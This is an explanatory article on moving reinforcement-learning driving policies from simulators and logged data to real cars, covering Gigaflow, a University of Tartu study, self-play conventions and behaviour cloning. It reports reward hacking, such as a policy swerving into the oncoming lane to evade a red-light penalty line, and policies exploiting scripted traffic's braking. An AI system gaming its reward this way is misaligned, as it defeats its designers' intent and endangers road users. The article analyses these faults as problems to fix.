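# Moving reinforcement learning driving policies from simulation and logged data to a real vehicle fleet

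## What it means for a driving policy to transfer

A driving policy is the part of an automated vehicle's software that takes in what the vehicle observes and chooses a driving action, such as a steering angle or an acceleration. Today it is usually a neural network. Engineers can train it by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Trial and error on public roads would cause real crashes, so nearly all trials take place in a simulator or draw on recordings of past driving. A policy transfers if it then drives about as well on the road as it did in training. Any shortfall is called the sim-to-real gap.

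Engineers disagree about how to close this gap. Some train the policy against copies of itself in fast, schematic simulators. Others start from recordings of human drivers, focus on simulating camera and lidar data, or give the learned policy only one narrow job, such as choosing a car's speed on a motorway. They use many of the same terms, though, and one manoeuvre is enough to introduce most of them.

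### A left turn in the terms of reinforcement learning

A car is approaching an unprotected left turn in a country that drives on the right. The light is green but there is no arrow, so the car has to cross the oncoming lane through a gap in the traffic. Ten times a second, the driving policy receives an *observation* and responds with an *action*. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) describe a policy that they hope to run on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. Its observation contains the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, 200 pieces of road, the state of the traffic lights, and the car's own speed and next waypoints. Its action combines one of 13 steering angles with one of 7 accelerations. After each action, the world moves on and the policy receives a *reward*, which is usually close to zero but sharply negative after a crash.

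Training maximises the *return*, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + …

The discount factor g lies between 0 and 1. With g = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The choice of rewards matters more than it looks. The chip maker NVIDIA, in a guide to training its own Alpamayo driving models, offers a deliberately simple sample: +1 for progress, −10 for a collision, −5 for leaving the road, and a small charge for straying from the recorded path. Suppose that the +1 arrives when the car clears the junction. Going now clears it in three seconds, which is worth 0.74 after discounting. Waiting for a safe gap clears it in eight, worth 0.45. A crash would come after two seconds and cost 8.2. On these numbers the two choices break even when going now carries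 a 3.3% chance of a crash, and below that the policy with the highest return goes. No sensible driver would accept a one-in-thirty chance of a collision to save five seconds. Yet nothing in the training has malfunctioned. (NVIDIA presents the weights as a starting point and advises adding terms for the failures that turn up.)

Policy-gradient methods train the network, which gives each action a probability, say 20% for going and 80% for waiting. The algorithm runs the policy many times and estimates each action's *advantage* A, which is how much better the return was than the average from that situation. It then moves the network's weights in the direction of the average of ∇log π(a|s)·A, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out this estimator, which makes actions with above-average returns more likely.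 An update can overshoot, because the data came from the old policy and become a poor guide once the new one behaves differently. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the step. PPO takes the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises the smaller of ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A, where clip keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, an update that raises the probability of a successful "go" from 20% to 24% improves the objective, but raising it further adds no improvement until the new policy has collected a fresh batch of driving data.

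### Why the training left the road

All of this can in principle happen on a real car, and in 2018 the British company Wayve tried it. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, put a camera on a two-seat electric Renault Twizy and let it learn to follow the lane on 250 metres of private road. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the return amounted to the distance driven before an intervention. Exceeding 10 km/h also ended the episode. While the driver put the car back in the middle of the lane, the on-board computer updated the network. (The algorithm was deep deterministic policy gradients, which unlike PPO reuses old experience from a buffer.)

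Wayve reports that the policy learned from raw camera images in 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and then needed one intervention in the test. A version that worked from compressed images took 11 episodes and 15 minutes and needed none. Driving straight ahead needed 11 interventions, so the task was not trivial, but it was easy. The policy did not have to deal with traffic, because the team cancelled the episode and restored the earlier network when another driver wanted to use the road.

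Kendall and his co-authors acknowledged that this approach has limits. As the car improves, interventions become rare and the policy has less to learn from. A car rewarded for the distance it drives without intervention may also learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK, which is equivalent to the left turn described above. Exploration was limited too, because the random noise that the algorithm added to the car's actions had to stay mild enough for the safety driver to anticipate.

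Learning to drive by reinforcement learning can also take a great deal of experience. Wayve's raw-image policy learned from about 300 metres of driving, but *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used 1.6 billion simulated kilometres to obtain a policy that copes with traffic. According to *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), PPO works well when it has billions of samples. At ten decisions a second, one billion samples is more than three years of non-stop driving, and much of the early driving is terrible. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues for simulation because a simulated crash costs next to nothing and still teaches the policy something, while a real one can threaten lives.

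### Three kinds of simulator and two kinds of test

An abstract simulator represents traffic as positions, speeds and lanes, without camera or lidar data. PufferDrive, the open-source simulator that Cornelisse and her co-authors built, is of this type. It models a flat world seen from above and runs at 300,000 steps a second on one graphics processor, by its developers' measurement. Each step covers a tenth of a second, so PufferDrive simulates over eight hours of driving every second. The policies in *Comfort by Construction* (2026) trained in it for 2 billion steps, the equivalent of six years of driving, which PufferDrive can simulate in less than two hours at that speed.

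In log replay, the other road users repeat the movements that a real vehicle recorded, whatever the policy does. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulator that can do this with Waymo's public motion data, which hold over 250 hours of urban driving in nine-second snippets. Instead of replaying their movements, Waymax can also control the other cars with the intelligent driver model (IDM), a simple rule that makes a car brake for whatever is directly ahead. Waymax is also an abstract simulator, since it has no camera or lidar data.

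A sensor simulator produces the images or lidar returns that the vehicle would receive. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built CARLA, an open simulator that runs on a game engine and includes streets, pedestrians and 18 combinations of light and weather. It also let them stage events too dangerous to arrange on a real road, such as a child running out in front of the car. Because the realistic simulation ran slowly, they stopped their RL training at 10 million steps, about 12 days of simulated driving, to limit the computing cost.

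Engineers also test policies in open loop and closed loop. An open-loop test shows the policy a recording and compares its output with what the human driver did. If the policy steers two degrees too far left, the next frame still shows the car where the human had put it. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the policy's steering, and the policy has to drive from wherever the car ends up. Small errors can therefore accumulate in closed loop, as they can on the road, but not in open loop. Log replay combines the two methods. The policy controls its own car, but all other traffic follows the recording, so an oncoming driver who would have braked for a badly timed left turn keeps going and hits the turning car.

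### Where the gap comes from

Sensing is the most obvious difference. In Wayve's simulator, raw camera images worked about as well as images compressed by an autoencoder, a network that summarises a picture in a few numbers. On the road, the raw-image policy took three times as many episodes and still needed intervention, so the simulator results did not show which design was better. Wayve reported only the best run of each, which leaves the size of the difference uncertain. The Tartu policy has yet to be tested with imperfect sensing. Its simulator supplies perfect information about surrounding vehicles, but at a real junction a van waiting to turn the other way can hide the motorcycle behind it. The policy's designers say they will have to add hidden objects and detection errors to the simulation.

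Vehicle dynamics cause problems that are harder to see. A real car responds to commands late and imperfectly. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) compares two policies on a real vehicle, one trained with a model of the lag in the steering and powertrain and one trained without it. The policy trained without the lag model steered late and was significantly slower. *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) also found, on a real vehicle, that training has to include actuator delays. In a 2018 robot experiment described in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), the success rate on the real robot was 0.89 when training included random delays and 0.29 when it did not. At the left turn, half a second of unmodelled lag is enough to make a safe gap too short.

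A policy can come to depend on how other road users react to it. Fu and his co-authors trained a policy among IDM cars, which always brake for a vehicle in front of them. It collided in 6.5% of episodes against IDM traffic and in 25.15% against log replay. Some of the extra collisions happened because recorded cars cannot brake to avoid the policy's car. But a policy trained against log replay collided in only 8.67% of episodes in the same test, so most of the increase comes from training among IDM cars. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks built on IDM traffic, that a policy learns to exploit the braking rule. Both of Fu's tests took place in a simulator, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how large the effect would be among human drivers, some of whom speed up to close a gap.

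A simulator with accurate physics can still have a flawed reward. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises the policy for crossing it. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by their policy in CARLA and found that in about 16% of them it had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the end of the line. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns the reward as written while defeating its purpose. The other 84% or so came from a mismatch between the two simulators' rules. In training, a car that had crossed the line before the light turned red did not count as running the light, while CARLA requires the car to have driven fully into the junction by then.

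The remaining differences are in place and conditions. In the 2017 CARLA experiments, the RL policy completed 34% of single-turn routes in the town where it had trained, 16% in that town in unfamiliar weather, and 12% in a new town. That policy was weak, and later results are far better, but the problem persists in a milder form. The Tartu policy, which trained on a map of its own city, stopped halfway through some tight turns on CARLA's maps even though there was room to finish. The researchers suspect that its training included no turns like those.

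### How far a slightly wrong simulator can mislead

It would be useful to have a guarantee that a nearly correct simulator gives nearly correct results. RL theory has one, the simulation lemma, which Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace back to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Suppose that in every situation the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most e in total variation, which means that it misplaces at most a fraction e of the probability. Suppose also that the reward is the same in both worlds and lies between 0 and R at each step. Then the value of a policy, its expected return, differs between simulator and road by at most

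g·e·R / (1−g)².

The square comes from two factors of 1/(1−g). At each step, the real car has a chance of up to e of ending up somewhere the simulated car would not, and from there it can lose at most all its future reward, R/(1−g). This chance recurs over an effective horizon of about 1/(1−g) steps, which gives the second factor.

With g = 0.99, e = 0.001 and R = 1, the bound is 9.9, out of a greatest possible value of 100. So a simulator that is right to within one part in a thousand at every step can still misjudge a policy by a tenth of the scale. With e = 0.01 the bound is 99, so it is useless. Lobel and Parr showed that the usual proof overcounts, because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. Their corrected bound, which cannot be improved, gives 9.0 in the first case and about 50 in the second. They also point out that the error can double for a policy optimised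 inside the simulator, because that policy may look better there than it is, while the policy that would be best on the road looks worse. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how engineers fit the simulator, since sharper analysis can improve the bounds little further.

The bound is almost useless for rare crashes. At 30 miles an hour, a million miles takes about 33,000 hours, or 1.2 billion steps of a tenth of a second, so a type of crash that happens once in a million miles has a probability of less than one in a billion per step. A simulator that left it out would have an average error of less than a millionth of what e = 0.001 allows, and the policy's value would shift by less than 0.00001 on the scale of 100. The bound is also too loose to distinguish this policy from one that crashes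 ten times as often, because it allows a difference of 9.9.

Strictly, e in the lemma is the worst error in any situation, not the average. If a hidden motorcycle emerges from behind the van one time in ten, but never does in the simulator, then e is at least 0.1 and the bound exceeds the whole scale many times over. A bound that loose is no use to an engineer, but using the average error instead would hide the crash.

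### What a fleet adds to a single test car

A test car that drives eight hours a day at 30 miles an hour needs more than eleven years to cover a million miles, so it will probably never encounter the crash in that example. At the same rate, a fleet of 100 cars, the size of the one in the Interstate 24 test, would cover that distance in six weeks, and 1,000 cars would cover it in about four days. A fleet of 1,000 cars could therefore encounter events every week that a development team can reasonably call freak accidents.

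The cars in a fleet also differ in tyre wear, load, brakes and camera angle, so a policy tuned to one test car may work less well on another. Sisask's team prepared for this kind of uncertainty, though for a single real car. They gave each simulated vehicle its own tyre friction and response to steering and acceleration, up to 10% stronger or weaker than nominal, and hid these values from the policy. Without the variation in response, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Whether 10% would cover the differences within a real fleet is untested.

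A bigger worry is that cars running the same network share its faults, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. If a single test car had still used the oncoming-lane trick, the safety driver would have seen it at some junction and reported it. In a fleet, it could happen at every junction with that layout on the same day, until someone found the cause. Relying on a central server for maps or traffic speeds creates a similar risk, because a delayed message makes part of the policy's observation out of date in many cars at once.

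A software update can fix or introduce a fault across the whole fleet overnight. Each update also puts a different policy on the road, so miles driven by the old policy are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

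## The case for training by self-play in abstract simulators

Gigaflow, the simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, simulates a million miles of driving in about 13 minutes on one computer with eight graphics processors, for roughly eight dollars at public cloud prices. A fleet of 1,000 cars takes about four days to drive that far. Gigaflow trains by self-play, meaning that copies of the policy being trained drive all the other cars.

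Self-play also exposes a policy to more dangerous situations than recorded driving, which is mostly uneventful. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) puts the American collision rate at about one in 16,000 hours of driving, so a policy that learns from recordings hardly ever encounters a crash. In self-play, untrained copies of the policy crash all the time, and the policy learns from every collision, near miss and clumsy recovery. The same network drives the surrounding traffic, so the traffic improves as the policy does and nobody has to write harder scenarios by hand.

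The simulation lemma guarantees that a policy will transfer to the real road only if the simulator's error is tiny, and no abstract simulator is that accurate. Advocates of self-play rely on domain randomisation instead. They train a policy in thousands of simulated worlds with different errors, such as cars that steer too much or too little and drivers who stop for no reason. A policy that copes with all of them should cope with the real road as one more variation. If that works, a developer needs no human demonstrations and no fleet to collect them, and could train a policy for a new city from little more than its map.

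So far the evidence comes from simulators, and Gigaflow supplies the strongest piece of it.

### How Gigaflow trains a driver

An episode takes place in one of eight towns from CARLA, which the simulator stretches, skews or mirrors to make 128 versions. The simulator places up to 150 agents on the roads and gives each a destination and up to three waypoints. About 38,400 of these worlds run in parallel. One small network controls every agent in all of them. It has six million parameters, half of them in a critic that estimates the return.

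About three times a second, each agent receives a list of numbers instead of a camera picture. The list includes its own speed, steering angle and position in the lane, up to 80 points that mark the lanes ahead and their distance from the goal, and 80 more that trace the nearest road edges. It also includes the traffic lights and the position, size and velocity of the 20 nearest road users, but not where they are going. During training, the simulator deletes about half of the map points at random, partly to save memory and partly to imitate noisy sensors. The agent then chooses one of 12 actions, each a change in forward and sideways acceleration.

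The reward has terms for reaching waypoints, colliding, leaving the road, jerky driving, keeping to the lane and running red lights. Unusually, the simulator randomly draws new values for most of their coefficients for every agent in every episode. The collision coefficient ranges from 0 to 3, and the penalty for a crash is that coefficient plus a tenth of the agent's speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s, an agent with a coefficient of 0 loses 1 point by crashing, the same amount it earns at a waypoint, while an agent with a coefficient of 3 loses 4 points.

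Each agent receives its own coefficients as part of its observation, so a single network learns driving styles ranging from reckless to careful. An engineer can then get the careful driver by setting those inputs, without further training. Agents don't receive each other's coefficients, so at the unprotected left turn, the policy has to judge from how the oncoming car moves whether its driver's penalty for a crash is 1 point or 4.

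Gigaflow varies the vehicles in the same way. It multiplies each throttle and steering command by a factor between 0.8 and 1.25 and randomizes the limits on speed and acceleration. Vehicle lengths range from 0.8 metres, about the footprint of a pedestrian, to 7 metres. The policy receives these values as input, so it can learn to steer harder when the car responds weakly. On a real car, someone would have to measure the values before the policy could use them.

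The simulator deliberately makes some agents drive badly. Up to 5% of agents occasionally stop receiving the positions of other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The policy has to cope with these agents, but it does not learn to drive like them because the simulator drops their experience from the training data.

Even stopping at red lights depends on details of the reward. With Gigaflow's discount factor of 0.999 per step, a ten-second wait reduces a reward's value by about 3% and a one-minute wait reduces it by 18%, so long red lights would teach some agents to run them and accept the penalty. The team therefore capped red lights at ten seconds in training, and reports that the finished policy still waits at longer lights in other simulators.

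Gigaflow trains its policy with PPO but discards every sample whose advantage is below 1% of the recent maximum. Most driving is uneventful, and an action that turns out as well as expected has an advantage near zero, so the policy learns almost nothing from it. Discarding these samples removes about 80% of the data and more than doubles the speed of training. A full run takes just under ten days and covers 9,500 years of simulated driving.

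### Three million kilometres among copies

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 that a single policy beat specialised systems on three benchmarks without training on recordings from any of them. On CARLA's test routes it scored 93, against 90 for the best rival in the same set-up. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, it scored 93.8 against 92.2. On Waymax it scored 99.2 against 94.3, though the team devised the scoring formula itself. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 Waymax scenes. The team watched all 187 and held its policy responsible for five. Most of the others involved simulated cars that swerved into it or scenes that began with two road users already overlapping.

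Gigaflow is best known for a long test in which the policy drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as collisions or departures from the road. The team compares this with human averages of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco.

The comparison with human drivers favours the policy because the simulated test was easier than real driving. The team put 50 agents in each world, all of them copies of the policy with their inputs set for cautious driving. It removed the random variation in how vehicles respond, replaced the erratic traffic lights with regular ones, had the policy decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and made every car treat itself as 10 cm larger on each side. Human crash rates include crashes involving drunk drivers, rain, and vans blocking the view.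 Three million kilometres is good evidence that copies of a careful policy can share a road with each other almost indefinitely, but nobody plans to deploy the policy on such a road.

The work was also "conducted entirely in simulation", and Cusumano-Towner and his co-authors write that engineers will have to apply transfer techniques before anyone can make claims about self-play in the physical world. Their abstract mentions tests amid human drivers, but the human part is limited. In both nuPlan and Waymax, IDM controls how the other cars accelerate and brake. Waymax's cars follow the paths that people drove, and nuPlan's only start where people were. The Gigaflow policy did not train among IDM cars, so it cannot have learned to exploit their braking as Fu's policy did. But IDM cars always brake for whatever is in front of them, so a policy that takes another driver's turn can still avoid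 a collision.

### A university tries it on its own city

The first substantial test by outsiders came from the University of Tartu in August 2026. Sisask and colleagues trained a policy on a detailed map of Tartu. The map has 436 km of drivable lanes, including roundabouts, residential crossings where traffic from the right has priority, and junctions with up to 16 incoming lanes. They used PufferDrive and added most of Gigaflow's techniques, including the random reward coefficients. Each episode placed 32 vehicles controlled by the policy in a 200 by 200 metre square, along with parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths.

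They trained two networks of about 600,000 parameters each, a Transformer and a simpler design called Deep Sets, which is closer to Gigaflow's. Each network trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. They then ran both on the test routes of CARLA's Leaderboard 1.0, where the driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
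|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 638,000 | 596,000 |
| Simulated driving in training | 9,500 years | 57 years | 630 years |
| Training map | Variants of CARLA towns | Tartu | Tartu |
| Steering and throttle factors | 0.8 to 1.25, given to the policy | 0.9 to 1.1, hidden | 0.9 to 1.1, hidden |
| CARLA driving score | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| Route completed | 97% | 84% | 56% |
| Collisions with vehicles per km | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
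| Red-light violations per km | 0.01 | 2.20 | 1.18 |
| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

Judging by the rows below it, the Transformer's score of 29 against 93 seems to reflect a specific weakness in following traffic rules, where it lost most of its points. CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a car. The Transformer hit other vehicles less often than Gigaflow did on these routes, and about as often across all three CARLA benchmarks that the team tried.

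Mismatched rules account for most of the red-light violations, and the oncoming-lane trick accounts for the rest. Mismatched rules also affected the stop-sign results. Tartu's map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the team treated every such line as a yield line and attached no penalty to crossing it. In 62% of 117 recorded stop-sign violations, there was nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the policy stopped for the other vehicle, but before or after the line. The remaining 14% were dangerous. The policy clearly drives better than its score of 29 indicates, but 14% is still a lot for a policy meant for public roads.

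Scoring does not explain other failures. The policy left its route in 45% of the scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint and it turned in another direction. It got stuck in 17%. In Waymax, where CARLA's rules do not apply, the Transformer collided in 2.2% of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43%.

### Why the steering had to be slightly wrong

PufferDrive lets a policy set the steering angle directly. A command of ten degrees always produces exactly ten degrees, so during training the policy can learn a fixed mapping from bends to steering angles. CARLA passes the command through a simulated car with more complicated dynamics, and the same ten degrees may produce more or less of a turn. The mapping is then wrong at every step, which is probably why the Tartu policies failed in CARLA until the team varied how each car responds.

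With hidden gains of 0.9 to 1.1 on each vehicle's steering and acceleration, a request for ten degrees produces anything from nine to eleven, and the policy has no way to look up which. What it does receive is its distance from the middle of the lane and its angle to it. The recipe that works across all the gains is to steer, check where the car has ended up a tenth of a second later, and correct. That is feedback control, and it works on a car whose exact response the designers never modelled. (The Transformer receives only the present moment, so it cannot even estimate the gain from its recent past. The Deep Sets network has a memory and perhaps could.)

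With modest randomisation, the Transformer completed most of the route in CARLA, which stood in for an unfamiliar car. This may be the study's most encouraging result for real-world driving, but it is still a transfer from one simulator to another. A gain changes how strongly a car responds but not how late, so a policy trained without actuator lag may still over-correct on a car that has it.

### What the score can and cannot settle

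The Tartu team did not set out to reproduce Gigaflow's scores, so its result is not a failed replication. Its networks are a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less training. Gigaflow trained on altered versions of the towns used in its CARLA tests, whereas the Tartu policies had not trained on those towns at all. The actions and rewards also differ. Sisask and his co-authors found the Gigaflow paper's account of the reward at stop lines contradictory, so they could not be sure how their own differed. They also cannot explain why Gigaflow ran so few red lights, since as far as they can tell it modelled the lights in much the same way as they did.

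The Tartu team's first proposal for further work is scale, meaning longer training and larger networks. There is good reason to try longer training. In Gigaflow, many of the harder skills emerged only between 100 billion and a trillion steps, or roughly 950 to 9,500 years of driving, and the Tartu Transformer stopped at 57 years. But the Deep Sets network trained on eleven times as much driving as the Transformer and scored only one point more, while completing much less of the route. The team's preliminary experiments with larger networks also brought little improvement, so it settled on small ones. Scale may still be the answer, but these experiments do not show that it is.

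The second obstacle is the reward. A penalty for being inside a junction on red would be easy to add and would remove the incentive for the oncoming-lane trick. But Sisask and colleagues say they cannot yet reward yielding, because they have not found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a line.

The third is perception. The team considers it realistic to assume a perfect map of Tartu, but not perfect detection of everything that moves there.

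### Real maps, scripted strangers and cameras

Other groups worked on some of the same gaps in 2026. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, describe a simulator from Applied Intuition, a vehicle software company. They object that Gigaflow's streets are synthetic, that it uses one motion model for everything from pedestrians to trucks, and that it has no roadworks, crash scenes or jaywalkers.

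TerraZero takes its road layouts from real maps in the Waymo and nuPlan datasets and procedurally generates the events on them. The same junction can have cones across one lane in one episode and a rear-end collision in the next. Trucks have their own dynamics, with tyre forces. In 30% of cases the simulator hides a vehicle's goal, so the policy also has to learn to follow the road without one. Scripted vehicles, some of which use IDM, drive alongside the copies of the policy to break the symmetry of self-play, because a policy that only meets itself can settle into conventions that don't work with other drivers.

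The company reports that TerraZero's policy scores 94.19 on the nuPlan test, where Gigaflow scored 93.8. The gain is small, and TerraZero had the advantage of training on nuPlan's maps, which Gigaflow had never used, and among IDM cars, which also make up the moving traffic in the test. More interestingly, policies trained this way drove on the left on maps with left-hand traffic without being instructed to. *SHRED* (2026) adds more variety by training cars, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own dynamics, rewards and goals.

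All of these policies receive exact positions and speeds, which a car with cameras does not have. One remedy is to train a second, camera-based network to copy the first, but *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this builds in a flaw. The original policy may slow down because its input includes a cyclist behind a parked van. The copy receives only an image of the van, so it learns to slow down when nothing in its input explains why.

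Yin's team, most of whom work at the French car-parts supplier Valeo, therefore put the camera view inside self-play. Their simulator, Pictura, draws each agent a crude picture in which cars are coloured boxes and lanes are lines, with no textures or lighting. This simplicity lets it run at 500,000 agent-steps a second on one processor. Their policy, Alberti, learned from 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km of driving. It drove nearly as well as a version that received exact positions, and better than that version when both were moved to street layouts from Waymo's recordings. The team also reports that Alberti slows down where its view ends and speeds up once the road ahead is clear, as one would hope at the van. Alberti has so far driven only among coloured boxes, and the team leaves matching them to real camera images for later work.

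Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, trained a large network to drive from images. They considered reinforcement learning from images too computationally demanding for a network that size, so they first trained a teacher by self-play on exact positions. The student network then drove every car in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws objects as boxes. In each situation the student reached, the teacher supplied the path it would have taken, which taught the student to recover from its own mistakes. Finally, the team adjusted only the part of the student network that processes images, using pairs of simulated and real images of the same scene.

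In HUGSIM, which rebuilds recorded streets as photorealistic 3D scenes, the student averaged 38.5 out of 100, against 38.1 for the best comparable network that had learned from human driving. It completed half of each route on average. On the hardest group of routes it scored 21.6, while a version of the same network trained on human driving scored 32.5. This gap is surprising because the method's main advantage is supposed to be robustness in unusual situations.

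In October 2026 Applied Intuition reported a similar method for going from TerraZero to cameras, which extends its earlier *TerraTransfer* (2026). Xiong and colleagues trained a self-play teacher for 96 hours, over 2.4 billion simulated km, and then trained a camera network to match the teacher's choices on about two million images paired with exact descriptions of the scene. The images did not need to come with a record of good driving. The company says the network beats every published imitation-based method on HUGSIM, but its training included 300,000 images rendered by HUGSIM, so it had already trained on images that look like those in the test.

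None of these projects offers a road test as evidence, and the closest they come to a real vehicle is using real camera images. The Tartu team names a car and a city but says its collision and off-road rates are still too high to drive there.

### Conventions that human drivers do not share

Suppose two cars reach a junction together, one on the main road and one on a side road. Going first is worth 1 point, waiting for the other car is worth 0.9, and both waiting is worth 0. If both go, each driver loses 10 points. The two good solutions are for the main road always to go first or for the side road always to go first, and either earns the pair 1.9 points. Nothing in self-play favors the first, which is the one in the highway code. If self-play settles on the second, copies of the policy will coordinate perfectly as long as they meet only each other. But when one of them meets a human who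 follows the highway code, both cars will go if the human is on the main road, and both will wait if the human is on the side road.

Sisask's team in Tartu built 63 scenes in which one vehicle approached on a main road and another from a side road with a stop line, timed to collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the vehicle on the main road gave way even though it had priority. The team then hid the stop lines from the policy and ran all 63 scenes again. The outcome changed in only one, where the car on the side road began to yield. The policy was evidently using something other than the stop line to decide which vehicle should yield, perhaps speed or distance.

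A human on that main road would expect to go first. The policy receives the other car's speed and would probably brake if that car didn't slow down, so most of these meetings might end in hard braking and annoyance rather than a crash. But the experiment included no human drivers, so its record of zero collisions doesn't show whether the policy would avoid hitting them.

The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk in 39% of the scenes. If the pedestrian was already crossing, it usually steered behind them, but in 15% of cases it drove across in front. Its reward did not cover courtesy to pedestrians, so it is perhaps surprising that it stopped that often.

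Gigaflow's designers anticipated at least part of this problem. They included random coefficients and erratic drivers so that the policy could not count on cooperation and had to watch what each car actually does. This is the best answer that self-play has, and it surely helps, but the Tartu results suggest that it has limits. Cars with a collision coefficient below 0.1 took part in 49% of the crashes late in training, although only about 19% of pairs of cars would include one. The other driver's level of caution made little difference. The policy also got stuck in CARLA when it pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, because both stopped and neither gave way. If the other car had been a copy of the policy, one of them might well have moved. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of others.

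Waymo runs a contest that scores simulated traffic by how closely it matches recorded motion. Gigaflow, which has never used human data, scores 0.62, against 0.66 for the top entry in its comparison and 0.72 for recorded human driving. Its score is less impressive than it looks, because cars that do not move at all score 0.50. Gigaflow does well at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. On speed alone it scores 0.26, against 0.43 for the top entry, so it often drives at speeds that people in the same place would not choose, which matters because other drivers use speed to guess what a car will do next.

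*SPACeR* (2025) makes the general objection that policies that maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. The objection applies more to some conventions than to others. TerraZero's policies could drive on the left because the map gives the direction of each lane. Maps don't show who goes first at a narrow gap, or what it means when an oncoming driver slows slightly, and the Tartu team has not managed to write even the formal version of yielding into a reward. One way to supply these conventions is to anchor self-play to human driving, as both *SPACeR* and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) do, but this requires some of the recordings that self-play was meant to avoid.

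## The case for starting from logged human driving

Recordings of human driving contain the conventions that self-play lacks. They show that the car on the side road waits, how long a gap people want before turning left, and how much room they leave a cyclist. Engineers don't have to specify these conventions in a reward. Advocates of logged data therefore want to train a policy to copy people first, and to use RL only to correct what the copying gets wrong.

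Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo and Google argued in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) that imitation should guide the policy where recordings are plentiful, and a reward should take over where they are scarce. The reward can then be very simple, because it only has to cover safety.

Recordings may also narrow the sim-to-real gap. Waymo's logs list other road users as the car's perception system measured them, while a self-play simulator supplies exact positions. Mahmud and Huang argue in *Learning a Safe Driving Policy for Urban Area from Real-world Data* that RL on real recordings could significantly reduce transfer problems. They trained a policy with PPO on logs from Palo Alto, but tested it only in simulation and left out pedestrians and cyclists.

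The logs help much less with vehicle dynamics. They recorded how each car moved but not its steering and acceleration commands, so Lu's team worked out which commands would have produced that motion in a simple model of a car. The policy then trained on the same model. If the model omits a lag in the steering, the policy trains without that lag, even though the recordings came from real cars.

### Why a copy drifts

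Behaviour cloning trains a network by supervised learning to give a high probability to whatever the human did. All its examples come from situations that human drivers got into. If the network steers slightly too far left in a bend, the car might end up 20 cm from where people usually drive. The network has fewer examples there, so its next steering angle is a worse guess. A few seconds later the car may be at the edge of the oncoming lane, where the recordings contain no examples.

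Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the classical result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert meets, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the clone's total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

If a clone makes 100 decisions in ten seconds of driving, with an error rate of one in a thousand, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in an open-loop test. In closed loop, if it never recovers from its first mistake, every later action is wrong too, and the average is 4.9. Over twenty seconds, the open-loop average doubles to 0.2, but the closed-loop average rises almost fourfold to 18.8. (The bound is 10 mistakes for ten seconds and 40 for twenty.) If the clone could always get back to normal driving within five steps, it would make only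 about 0.5 mistakes in ten seconds and 1 in twenty.

So the clone needs to learn how to recover, and good drivers rarely demonstrate that. Ross and his co-authors proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) as a remedy. The clone drives, an expert labels every situation it reaches with the right action, and the clone trains again on the enlarged dataset. Mistakes then grow only linearly with time, if the expert could recover quickly from them. The team tested DAgger on video games, including a kart racer, and on character recognition. In a real car, someone would have to ride along while the clone made mistakes and supply the correct steering angle at each moment. Rowe and colleagues could use the same idea with little effort because their expert was another network.

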